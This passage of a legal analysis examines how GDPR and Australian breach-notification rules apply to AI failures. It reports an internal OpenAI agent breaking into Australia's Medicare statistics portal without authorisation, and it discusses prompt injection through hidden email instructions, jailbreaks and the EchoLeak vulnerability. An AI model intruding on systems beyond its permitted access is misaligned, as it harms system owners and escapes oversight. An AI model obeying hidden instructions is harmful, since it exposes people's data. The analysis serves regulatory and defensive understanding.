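The 72 hours start when the controller becomes "aware" of the breach, which the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) define as having a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has occurred and has compromised personal data. In *Contribution to the Public Consultation on the EDPB Template*, Tfeyl (2026), a Paris lawyer who acts as data protection officer for several organisations, asked the EDPB to print this definition on its notification form. Tfeyl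 finds the moment of awareness often ambiguous, especially for smaller companies without a security team.

A strange outgoing message alone probably doesn't start the 72-hour period, but the period can start before the company finishes investigating. The company also can't postpone awareness by declining to investigate, because the EDPB expects it to act on any initial alert. If it leaves a suspicious attachment unopened for five days, the authority is likely to question the delay.

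Suppose the file in the email case lists 1,900 customers of a heating company, with their addresses, telephone numbers and bank account numbers. A software vendor supplies the assistant and acts as the company's processor. The events might then run as follows:

- Tuesday, 09:10. A sales clerk finds a message in her sent folder that she did not write. It went to an unknown address on Monday afternoon with an attachment. She tells the IT department, which now has an alert to investigate.
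- Tuesday, 09:40. IT cuts off the assistant's access to email and saves its logs.
- Tuesday, 11:30. IT opens the attachment and recognises the customer file. The company is now reasonably certain that an outsider has personal data, so the 72 hours begin and will end on Friday at 11:30. Nobody knows yet why the assistant sent the file, and the deadline doesn't depend on the answer.
- Tuesday, 14:00. The company asks the vendor what the assistant had read before it sent the message.
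- Wednesday, 10:00. The data protection officer assesses the risk. A stranger with these details could send a convincing false invoice for a boiler repair. The company decides to notify the authority and, because it considers the risk of fraud high, the customers too.
- Thursday, 10:00. The company files its notification and marks it incomplete. It describes the breach, names a contact, sets out the likely consequences and explains what it has done so far.
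- Thursday, 15:00. It writes to the customers and tells them to check any invoice by telephone before paying.
- The following Wednesday. The vendor's logs show hidden instructions in an email that appeared to come from a supplier. The company sends the authority a follow-up.

Telling the customers is the most debatable step. With only names and work email addresses leaked, the company could reasonably have found a risk but not a high one, and notified only the authority. The timing is less debatable because the law requires notification "without undue delay". The 72 hours are an outer limit, so a company that has everything it needs on Wednesday shouldn't wait until Friday.

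Article 33 allows a company to supply the information in phases. The ICO gives a similar example in which a company knows that an intruder opened files containing personal data but not how the intruder got in or whether they copied anything. The company notifies within 72 hours and sends the rest later. In Tfeyl's experience, small companies often hesitate to submit an incomplete form and instead send a complete one late. The temptation to wait may be strong in prompt-injection cases, since the cause could go unidentified in a vendor's logs for weeks.

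The vendor has a duty to alert the company. If the vendor's monitoring had caught the message on Monday evening, the company's 72 hours would normally have begun earlier, as soon as the vendor told it. The GDPR doesn't set a deadline in hours for the vendor's alert, so the contract should. The company remains responsible for assessing the risk and notifying the authority.

### The jailbreak, the injury and the intruding agent

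The jailbreak case is not a personal data breach because it involves no personal data. The definition requires a breach of security that affects someone's personal data, so defeating a safeguard is not enough, even if one could call that a breach of security in ordinary speech. *AI in Business Operations* reaches the same conclusion about a harmless jailbreak. The developer doesn't even have to enter the jailbreak in the breach register. If the same trick made the chatbot reveal another customer's order history, that would be an unauthorised disclosure, and the company would have to assess the risk as in the email case.

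The case of the chatbot whose advice leads to serious injury also falls outside the GDPR's breach rules, however severe the injury is, because nobody lost, altered or disclosed personal data. The EU AI Act has a separate duty to report serious incidents, with its own conditions.

In the agent case, the agent is assumed to have read no personal data, so there is again no breach. But the server's owner at first knows only that an intruder was on a machine that may hold customer records, and it has to check its logs to find out what the intruder opened. If it finds that the agent probably reached the records, it may have to notify before it can be sure, and withdraw the notification later.

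The owner also has this duty, as controller of the data on the server. The company that ran the agent is not the controller of those data, and Article 33 does not require it to report the intrusion.

### Client records in a public chatbot

Regulators have said more about employees who paste client records into chatbots. In August 2024 the Dutch data protection authority warned that it had received several notifications of such breaches. An employee at a general practice had entered patients' medical data into a chatbot, and someone at a telecoms company had entered a file with customers' addresses. The authority was concerned that chatbot providers gain access to data they have no right to, and that most of them store what users enter.

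The Dutch authority considers the disclosure a data breach if an employee uses the chatbot against the employer's rules, but not if the employer's policy allows it. Permitted use is still often unlawful for other reasons. This fits Helbing's distinction between a failure of security and processing without a legal basis.

It also means, awkwardly, that a firm that bans public chatbots has to consider notifying the authority whenever an employee ignores the ban, while a firm that carelessly permits them may have nothing to notify. The authority can still fine the careless firm for unlawful processing, and at a higher maximum rate, but it is less likely to find out. Either firm can avoid this problem by giving its staff a chatbot under a contract that makes the provider its processor and bars the provider from using the data for its own purposes.

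In the test case, the paste is a breach if it broke the firm's rules. Whether the firm must notify depends on what the records contain and who received them. An AI company is a known recipient that can delete a conversation on request, so it is more like the insurance agent than the attacker in the email case. For a list of business contacts, a confirmed deletion might reduce the risk enough that the firm need only record the breach in its register. Deletion is less likely to be enough for medical records. It is also less likely to be enough if the employee used a consumer account whose terms let the provider train on what users type, because deleting the conversation may not undo the training.

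### Memorised data and false statements

If a model reproduces a private person's telephone number from its training data, the first question is whether the model contains personal data at all. The Hamburg data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a large language model does not store personal data as such. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB said instead that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to extract that data from it, on purpose or by accident. *AI in Business Operations* notes that the French authority also thinks memorisation can bring a model within the GDPR.

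The disagreement matters less once the number appears in an answer, because a telephone number on a user's screen is personal data on either view. The remaining question is whether it appeared because of a breach of security. The case for a breach is fairly strong if the developer had trained the model to withhold such details and a user found a way around the safeguard. It is weaker if the number was on a public website and the model repeated it in answer to an ordinary question. That may be unlawful processing, but it is hard to say whose security failed. A single public number would also often pose too little risk to require notification, while a method that extracts thousands of private numbers would pose enough.

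A false statement about a person involves a different part of the GDPR. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT about himself. The chatbot falsely answered that he had murdered two of his children, and included correct details about his family and home town. noyb based its complaint on Article 5's accuracy principle, which requires a controller to keep personal data accurate and to correct or erase what is wrong.

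An "alteration" of personal data can be a breach of integrity, but the term fits the invented murder poorly because the chatbot produced a new falsehood and left any existing record unchanged. It would fit better if a company's assistant had overwritten a correct entry in the man's customer file. The distinction matters because the accuracy principle has no 72-hour deadline and no duty to report the error to anyone. The man has to discover the statement himself and ask for a correction.

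### The ChatGPT leak of March 2023

The best-known GDPR case about a chatbot leak involved a software bug, not manipulation of a model. On 20 March 2023, the bug, in an open-source library, let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. It also exposed the names, email addresses, last four digits of card numbers and other payment details of about 1.2 per cent of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

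Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data at the end of that month. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine. It found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the leak, but much of the case concerned the legal basis for training on personal data, transparency and checks on users' ages. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

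The case is of limited use as a precedent for prompt injection. Few would dispute that showing one customer another's payment details is a breach, whatever the product. The leak came through ordinary software around the model, so the Garante didn't have to decide whether deceiving a model breaches security.

No company seems to have said publicly that it notified an authority under the GDPR in 2025 or 2026 because of a prompt injection. This is weak evidence that none did, because authorities rarely publish individual notifications and a company may truthfully describe the event as "unauthorised access" or "a misdirected email" without mentioning that an AI assistant was involved.

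### EchoLeak: a vulnerability without a known breach

In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and documents. An attacker could have made Copilot leak confidential information to them by emailing a user, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

On those facts, EchoLeak was not a personal data breach. The weakness could have led to a disclosure, but there is no sign that it did, and Article 33 applies only once something has happened to personal data. It therefore does not cover what Wei and Heim call hazards. It does apply before anyone suffers harm, because a company must report a disclosure that creates a risk even if no criminal ever uses the data.

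If an attacker had used EchoLeak before Microsoft fixed it, each affected organisation would have had to assess its own breach, because each is the controller of its own emails and documents. Most would have depended on Microsoft, as their processor, to tell them that anything had happened. An organisation in that position should therefore ask its supplier what "no customers affected" means. The statement gives much better assurance if the supplier has examined complete logs and found no misuse than if it has only received no complaints.

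### The EDPB's draft notification form

The same distinction appears in the EDPB's *Template [2026] for personal data breach notification* (2026), a draft form that the board adopted on 8 June. For a breach of confidentiality, the company can state either that it has reasonable evidence that nobody disclosed the data, or that disclosure is likely but it has no evidence of it. The company must also state when it became aware of the breach and how it discovered it, and give reasons if more than 72 hours have passed. It can file an incomplete notification, add to it later, or withdraw it, for example because a first assessment found no risk.

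The draft's field for the nature of the incident lists 23 specific types, from ransomware to paper left in an insecure place, and none mentions an AI system. The heating company could reasonably tick social engineering, data exfiltration, incorrect access permissions or personal data sent by mistake. It could use the free-text fields on the root cause and the software involved to explain the hidden instructions, so an official who read the form would understand what had happened. But nobody could count prompt injections across Europe from the ticked boxes alone.

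Tfeyl proposed three additions to the list: unintended disclosure through an AI system's output, data poisoning or another attack on a model, and unauthorised access through prompt injection. Tfeyl also suggested a field for companies to state whether the event is also a serious incident under the AI Act and whether they have told the authority responsible for such incidents.

The trade association Bitkom (2026) objects that the form is already too long. It counts 126 fields over about 30 pages and argues that this goes well beyond the four kinds of information that Article 33 requires. This is some reason to leave out the extra field on the AI Act, but little reason to leave out new options in an existing list. A company could read these options in a few seconds, and they would give regulators their first comparable figures on these incidents. The EDPB took comments until 5 August and says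 it will decide on a timeline afterwards (EDPB, 2026).

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU may soon require fewer of these notifications. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the proposal would extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and focus notification on higher-risk breaches. A company would have to tell the authority about a breach only if it was serious enough that the company must also tell the people affected, as the law firm McDermott explains in *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms*.

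None of this is law yet. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It includes the 96-hour deadline and revises which breaches companies must notify, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) had kept the high-risk threshold but gone back to 72 hours. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the October position. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February, and only then can the two negotiate a final text. Until the new rules take effect, the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold apply.

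The new threshold would matter more than the extra day. Today a company must notify unless a risk is unlikely. Under the May draft, it would have to notify only if a high risk is likely. This would raise the level of risk required and make not notifying the default, so a company unsure what a stranger could do with a file would have a reason to stay silent, whereas today it has a reason to notify.

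The heating company had already judged the risk high, so the new rule would change little for it except the deadline, which would move from Friday to Saturday. If the stolen file had held only names and work email addresses, the company would probably have to report the breach under the current rule, but would only have to record it in its register under the new one. Many leaks of pasted client records would also no longer have to be reported, though leaks of medical records usually would. Neither rule covers the jailbreak, the injury or the intruding agent.

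This would save companies and regulators a good deal of paperwork. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported both changes in February 2026, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, so the authorities that would receive fewer reports appear to accept this. But they would see fewer of the small incidents that show how attackers manipulate assistants. A prompt injection that exposes 40 email addresses poses little risk to the people concerned, but it may use the same method as one that later exposes 40,000 medical files. Under data protection law, whether the first incident must be reported depends on the risk to the people whose data it exposed, not on what the method could do elsewhere.

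The Commission also wanted companies to report incidents through a single EU portal. Six governments, including those of France and Germany, called the portal inadequate in a paper cited in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the October position replaces the portal with an entry point in each member state. In the May draft, one submission could satisfy the GDPR, NIS2 and the rules for banks, electronic identification services and critical infrastructure. The draft did not extend this to the AI Act, so a company whose AI failure triggered both the GDPR and the AI Act would still have to report it separately under each.

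### What would settle the question

The quickest remedy would be for the EDPB to publish a worked example in which an assistant with valid permissions sends a file to a stranger because of hidden text. Its existing examples cover ransomware, stolen devices and misdirected emails. The Omnibus might provide an opportunity, since the Council of the EU's May draft would have the EDPB list circumstances in which a breach is and is not likely to cause a high risk. The EDPB would publish the lists within nine months of the new rules starting to apply and review them at least every three years. Including a manipulated assistant on either list would mean the EDPB accepted that such an event can be a breach.

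Courts don't have to follow the EDPB, so only the EU's Court of Justice could give a binding answer. A national court could ask it whether a "breach of security" requires a protective measure to fail, or only that data reached someone with no right to it. The second reading would cover the email case and probably most cases where employees paste data against company rules. Memorised training data might need a separate ruling, because the Court would also have to decide when a model contains personal data.

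Such a case may take years to arrive, because a company that accepts the regulators' view will notify them, leaving nothing for a court to decide. A ruling would more likely come from a company that treated a prompt injection as a software error and challenged the resulting fine, or from a customer who sued that company for damages.

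## Australia's notifiable data breaches scheme and the Medicare portal incident

Since February 2018, the notifiable data breaches scheme in Part IIIC of the Privacy Act 1988 has required Australian organisations to report data breaches that are likely to cause serious harm. Its threshold is higher than the GDPR's and somewhat like the one the EU may adopt under the Digital Omnibus, so Australia's experience gives some idea of which breaches European regulators would no longer be told about. It is also relevant to whether a test of harm to individuals can get AI failures reported in time. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and the scheme did not require OpenAI to tell anyone.

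### Who must report, and what counts

The scheme covers Australian Government agencies and most organisations with an annual turnover above A$3 million, along with some smaller ones such as private health clinics. The Act also applies to foreign companies that do business in Australia. State governments have their own privacy laws, and most small businesses are exempt. A small electrical firm in Melbourne whose AI assistant sends a customer list to a stranger would usually not have to report it, while the same firm in Munich would have to follow the GDPR in full.

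The duty can arise when someone gains unauthorised access to personal information that an organisation holds, when the organisation discloses it without authority, or when the organisation loses it in circumstances where such access or disclosure is likely to follow. *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a guide from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator, lists two further conditions. The event must be likely to result in serious harm to at least one of the people concerned, and the organisation must have been unable to prevent that harm through remedial action. An event that meets all these conditions is an "eligible data breach".

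Australia's definition, unlike the GDPR's, doesn't mention a breach of security. If a company's assistant followed hidden instructions, it therefore doesn't help the company in Australia to argue that no security failed. The company can only dispute how much harm is likely to follow.

It can be hard to judge whether a breach is likely to cause serious harm. Coleman Greig's *Part 4*, a law firm guide, explains that "likely" means more probable than not. The harm can be physical, psychological, emotional, financial or reputational, but a person's distress at learning that a stranger has seen their details is not necessarily serious. The test is whether a reasonable person would conclude that serious harm is likely, given factors such as how sensitive the information is, whether encryption protects it and who has obtained it.

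Because serious harm to one person is enough to require notification, a larger leak is more likely to be reportable. Suppose each of the heating company's 1,900 customers has a one in 2,500 chance of losing a serious sum to fraud. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one victim is 1 − (1 − 1/2,500)^1,900, or about 53 per cent, and the company has to notify. With 100 customers and the same individual risk, the probability is about 4 per cent, and the company does not have to notify. Real risks are not independent, since a criminal either works through the whole list or ignores it, but a larger leak is still more likely to harm someone. An attacker who tests a new prompt injection on a small firm will therefore often cause a breach that nobody has to report.

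Remedial action can also remove the duty to notify. If an employee sends a file to the wrong person, and the recipient deletes it before anyone can misuse it, serious harm may no longer be likely, in which case the organisation need not tell anyone. This gives companies a good reason to contain a leak quickly. But no official ever learns of the leak, because Part IIIC has no equivalent of the GDPR's internal breach register.

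### Thirty days to find out

An organisation that only suspects an eligible breach must assess it reasonably and quickly, and must take all reasonable steps to finish within 30 days. Once it has reasonable grounds to believe an eligible breach has happened, it must give the OAIC a statement and notify the people at risk "as soon as practicable", according to the OAIC's *Quick reference guide for responding to data breaches*. If the organisation has those grounds by the third day of its assessment, it should start notifying people then and not wait for the 30 days to end.

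The GDPR's 72 hours run from when a company becomes aware of a breach, whereas Australia's 30-day assessment period starts when it suspects one. In the heating company's case, the Australian period would have started when the sales clerk found the strange message on Tuesday morning. By half past eleven, though, the IT department had recognised the customer file, so the company had only to judge how much harm was likely, and it would struggle to justify spending a month on that. A company under Australian law might still lawfully notify later than the German company, because "as soon as practicable" sets no fixed deadline.

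A larger difference is that Australia has one threshold for notifying both the regulator and the victims, while the GDPR has two. The OAIC therefore generally hears only about breaches serious enough that victims must be told too.

Courts enforce the assessment duty. In 2025 the Federal Court ordered Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company, to pay A$5.8 million over a breach that began with a hack in 2022. According to Interactive's *Data Breach Response Plan*, A$800,000 of the total was for failing to properly assess the breach and another A$800,000 was for notifying the regulator late. A company that decides not to investigate strange behaviour by its AI assistant therefore risks a penalty.

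### The test cases in Australia

The email case is probably an eligible breach if the file contains bank details or other information useful for fraud, and the organisation is large enough for the Act to apply. It probably isn't if the file contains only names and work email addresses. The assistant's vendor may also have a duty to notify, because Australian law makes each organisation that holds the information responsible for it and does not divide companies into controllers and processors. If both hold the same records, one notification is enough, so their contract should settle who sends it.

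An employee who pastes client records into a public chatbot may also cause an eligible breach. Australian law doesn't make the Dutch regulator's awkward distinction between banned and permitted chatbots. A disclosure is unauthorised if the Privacy Act doesn't permit it, even if office policy does. The firm still has to decide whether serious harm is more likely than not when the recipient is an AI company rather than a thief. It almost certainly isn't for a list of business contacts, but the firm would be unwise to assume the same for psychiatric notes.

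The scheme doesn't apply to a jailbreak that involves no personal information. It also doesn't apply when a user follows a chatbot's advice and is seriously injured. The statute's central test is "serious harm", but the harm has to come from access to personal information, its disclosure or its loss.

An intruding agent that reads no personal data doesn't cause an eligible breach either. But the server's owner may still have to assess whether the agent read any, which it can't do until it knows about the intrusion. The Medicare incident raised this problem.

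### Flood victims' records in ChatGPT

The best-known Australian leak through a chatbot happened at the NSW Reconstruction Authority, a state body that helps people in New South Wales after disasters. In March 2025 a contractor uploaded to ChatGPT a spreadsheet of applicants to a scheme that buys back or strengthens flood-prone homes. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* reports that the spreadsheet had more than 12,000 rows and that up to 3,000 people were exposed. The authority disclosed the leak in October, on a public holiday. The data included health information, according to Information Age's *NSW flood victims suffer data leak*.

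The NSW Reconstruction Authority said in its first statement, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, that it had not authorised the tool. It had no evidence that anyone had made the information public, but could not rule it out. Its later account, *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, gives the number of people affected as 2,031 and describes the person responsible as a former temporary staff member.

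Part IIIC did not cover the leak, even though the Australian Government had helped pay for the homes programme. The Reconstruction Authority is a state agency, so the New South Wales Privacy and Personal Information Protection Act 1998 applied. Since November 2023 that Act has had its own breach scheme, which also uses a serious-harm test and a 30-day assessment. Reports go to the NSW Privacy Commissioner.

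Nearly seven months passed between the upload and the public announcement. The authority may not have missed a deadline, because the 30-day assessment period starts when an agency suspects a breach, and a spreadsheet pasted into a website leaves few traces for an employer to find. The limit therefore does little to guarantee prompt notification, since an agency that doesn't log which outside tools its staff use may not suspect a breach for months.

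It is also debatable whether the upload met the legal threshold, which requires serious harm to be more likely than not. OpenAI was a known recipient, and a lawyer could argue that serious harm to any of the flood victims was possible but not probable. The authority contacted people and offered them support anyway, but an organisation facing less embarrassment might have decided on the same facts that it did not need to notify anyone.

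### AI in the national figures

The OAIC received 1,205 notifications in 2025, the most in any year since the scheme began and 8 per cent more than in 2024. Malicious or criminal activity accounted for 716. Health providers sent 225, and Australian Government agencies sent 118, almost one in ten. The regulator did not mention AI as a cause when it announced these figures.

The OAIC sorts breaches into malicious or criminal attacks, human error and system faults, so its totals don't show how many of the 1,205 breaches involved AI. A prompt injection would presumably count as an attack, an employee pasting personal information into a chatbot as human error, and an agent publishing the wrong file as a system fault. The flood victims' case would not be included because it was reported to the state.

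### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service is a public website with figures on medical services and spending. OpenAI had assigned research on medical spending to an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

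Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then gained access to the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 am. It was still 18 June in the United States, which probably explains why some accounts give that date. The agent made the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without using an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server.

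Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, did not know about the intrusion. OpenAI found it only when searching past training and evaluation runs, which Information Age says numbered in the billions. OpenAI had begun that search after the Hugging Face intrusion, and its security team had a record of the Medicare incident by 12 August.

OpenAI notified Services Australia of the incident at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. It said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. It also offered a briefing and supporting evidence. According to the tabled documents, OpenAI wrote to the address that members of the public can use to send in security tips, although Fischer and Presta describe it as a general enquiries mailbox.

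Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the email on the afternoon of Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They handled it much as they might have handled any reported flaw, starting to validate it on Monday and confirming it on Tuesday 15 September, when they also told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the government's own AI Safety Institute did not hear of it until nine days after OpenAI's email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), twelve days after OpenAI had offered them.

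The Prime Minister's office learned of the intrusion 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done, and then at least 29 more to tell Australia. The Australian Government took the remaining nine days to pass the news to the Prime Minister's office.

A reporting deadline for developers would mostly have shortened the middle period. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of 12 August, Services Australia would have received the email by 15 August, nearly four weeks earlier than it did. Earlier notice would have been useful even though the agent took no patient records, because anyone else who found the flaw could have used it until the agency learned of it. By then, OpenAI had known about the flaw for a month.

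OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then flew to Sydney to face a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

### Did anyone have a legal duty to report it?

OpenAI almost certainly had no duty to report the incident under the Privacy Act. The Act can apply to OpenAI because it does business in Australia, but the scheme covers information that an organisation itself holds, and Services Australia held whatever was on the server. According to OpenAI's findings, no one accessed personal information either.

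If the agent had downloaded patient records, Services Australia would have had to notify the patients and the OAIC once it found out. OpenAI would have had the records in its logs, but Part IIIC would still not have required it to report how they got there. Its own duty would have begun only if somebody without authority had then obtained them from OpenAI. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore takes a broader view, suggesting in an article on the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents that an AI provider would generally have to describe an eligible breach and recommend steps to those affected. That is hard to reconcile with a statute that puts the duty on whoever holds the information.

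Services Australia is in a different position because the scheme covers it as a government agency. On 11 September it learned that an outsider had run instructions on one of its servers. Whether this gave it reasonable grounds to suspect an eligible breach depends on what else the server held or could reach. OpenAI's assurance that no personal information was involved was useful, but OpenAI had caused the intrusion, so a careful agency would have checked for itself. If the assessment period began on 11 September, the agency had until 11 October to finish, by which time newspapers had been covering the incident for more than two weeks.

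Australia's other cyber-reporting laws don't fill the gap. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, operators in sectors such as energy, water, banking and health care must report cyber incidents to the Australian Signals Directorate. They have 12 hours if the incident significantly disrupts an essential service and 72 hours if its effects are less severe. According to a Parliament of Australia overview, a package of cyber laws in 2024 clarified how the Act applies to systems holding business-critical data. But the Act puts the reporting duty on the organisation responsible for the critical asset, not on an AI company whose agent breaks into it. The Act probably doesn't cover the Medicare portal either, because the portal is a website of spending statistics and the main health assets under the Act are hospitals with intensive care units.

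Under Part 3 of the *Cyber Security Act 2024* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024), a business that makes a ransomware payment has 72 hours to report it, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25*. The payment triggers the duty, so this rule doesn't cover an attack, however severe, if the victim refuses to pay. OpenAI's agent made no demand and nobody paid, so the duty did not arise.

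The remaining rule requires non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which are departments and agencies with no separate legal identity, to report cyber incidents to the Signals Directorate. Services Australia is one of them. In *Securing the nation*, the technology company Cisco argues that the obligation should extend to every Commonwealth body. Only 102 of the 194 such bodies in June 2025 were non-corporate, according to Insurance Business' *Australia's cyber posture shows progress*, and the Directorate found that reporting was inconsistent among them. Services Australia did report on the day it confirmed the flaw. The Commonwealth rule is probably the only Australian reporting rule that clearly applied to the incident, and it could not apply to OpenAI.

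Criminal law was not much help either. Sparke Helmore points out that the Criminal Code's hacking offences require proof of intent, the same obstacle prosecutors face in the United States.

One could defend this outcome because nobody's medical history leaked, so the privacy scheme rightly did not apply, and a breach notice would have frightened patients needlessly. But Australia had no other channel for OpenAI to report that one of its agents had broken into a government server without anyone asking it to. Although the OAIC has little use for that information, it would clearly be useful to the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and the owners of other websites the same agent might visit.

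### What the rapid review recommended

The government commissioned a review in September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) ran it with several other agencies, including the Signals Directorate and Services Australia, whose handling of the email was one of the matters under review. Australia has a Cyber Incident Review Board, created by the 2024 cyber laws to examine some incidents after the fact, and a more detached body like that might have been harder on the agencies. On 10 November ministers released only the 18 recommendations, but PM&C has since published the report.

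PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and concludes that Australia should demand major improvements in how AI companies report incidents. Like Arnold and Llerena, the review states that developers know their own models best. It also says that cooperation with them should be based on requirements to share information promptly and in detail.

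The reviewers also criticise the government, whose procedures for cyber incidents work for malicious attacks but did not suit an unintended intrusion. Officials were unsure how novel the event was, so they did not consider its wider implications early. The nine days inside government also show that a developer could meet a strict deadline and its report could still sit for a weekend with people who had no instructions to pass it on.

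Two of the recommendations deal with reporting directly:

- Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents.
- Recommendation 4 is that it explore ways to support timely reporting of AI incidents and near misses, for example by protecting developers and others who disclose them.

Near misses appear only in the second of these, so the reviewers may have had in mind something like the compromise proposed in the United States, which would make reports of actual incidents compulsory and reports of anything less voluntary and protected. The wording is too loose to be sure. If a firewall stops an agent at the last moment, the event could be a near miss for the website's owner and an incident of misaligned behaviour for the developer.

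The protection is modelled on Australia's existing "limited use" rule, which restricts what officials may do with information that a company gives the National Cyber Security Coordinator or the Signals Directorate about a cyber incident. The rule is meant to make companies feel able to ask for help early. A regulator can still obtain the same facts through its own powers, so the rule does not give companies immunity. It is closest to the narrowest kind of safe harbour described earlier.

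### What ministers announced and what is law

Ministers accepted all 18 recommendations, including one to consider a duty, but their acceptance did not create that duty. On the same day, they went further than the review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cyber security incidents. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

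Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists six obligations under consideration. Companies would have to report incidents rapidly, maintain security controls at every stage of development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with revised standards. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes these as duties for frontier developers. If the bill keeps that scope, a bank that deploys another company's agent would have no new duty when the agent fails.

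The Medicare incident strengthened the case for a reporting law but did not prompt the proposal. On 18 September, before the public or the Prime Minister's office knew about the portal incident, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026) described draft national standards that already included such reporting. By then, the government had shifted somewhat from its position in March that existing laws would remain the foundation.

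None of these plans is in force. If an Australian developer's agent broke into a hospital's server now but read no personal information, the developer would have no more duty to report it than OpenAI had in June. Under the plans, that intrusion would very likely be reportable. A harmless jailbreak might be too, if the bill defines "AI safety reporting" broadly. The email and the pasted client records would still fall mainly under the Privacy Act. The chatbot user's injury might or might not be reportable, depending on whether the bill covers harmful answers as well as misbehaving agents.

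The review also recommended looking at criminal law, including a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model causes harm that reasonable steps would have stopped. This offence would avoid the problem of intent. It could also make developers more cautious about volunteering information, so the government would need to draft the protections in recommendation 4 at the same time.

Reporters asked the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws, and Bot Mutiny reports that he did not answer directly. It is hard to see how an email sent 29 days after OpenAI recorded the intrusion could count as rapid. The 54 days before OpenAI recorded it are harder to judge. If the duty starts when a developer becomes aware of an incident, OpenAI could have satisfied it by reporting in mid-August, and a company that never reviewed its old test runs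 would have had nothing to report. The Privacy Act partly addresses this with a duty to assess suspected breaches, and Australian Clinical Labs was penalised A$800,000 for failing to meet it. But that duty applies only once a breach is suspected, and OpenAI seems to have suspected nothing until its models broke into Hugging Face.

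## Cyber-incident rules when no personal data is involved

An AI failure that exposes no personal data may still be reportable under laws that protect networks, services and digital products. Lawmakers wrote most of these laws with hackers, viruses and outages in mind, so they are hard to apply to a manipulated model. An attacker can use prompts to make an AI assistant send out a confidential file while every server and password works as designed. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether that is a security incident, and no court in the EU or the United States seems to have decided the question.

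### What the laws cover

The EU's NIS2 directive applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health care and digital infrastructure. They have to report only significant incidents. An incident is significant if it has caused or could cause "severe operational disruption of the services or financial loss for the entity concerned", or considerable damage to other people or organisations (European Union, 2022). A 2024 implementing regulation adds more specific tests for cloud providers, online marketplaces and some other digital businesses. For them, an incident is significant if, for example, it could cost the business more than €500,000 or 5 per cent of its annual turnover, whichever is lower, or could expose its trade secrets.

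The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU to report any "major" incident, meaning one with a high adverse impact on the systems behind their critical or important functions. They must send the first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

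The Cyber Resilience Act is the newest of the EU laws, and its reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026. It applies to manufacturers of "products with digital elements". Ruohonen and Timmers (2024), in *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*, take this term to include practically all IT products that connect to a network. Under Article 14, manufacturers must report any actively exploited vulnerability in a product and any severe incident that affects the product's security. The duty covers products already on the market, even those the manufacturer no longer supports. A manufacturer that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

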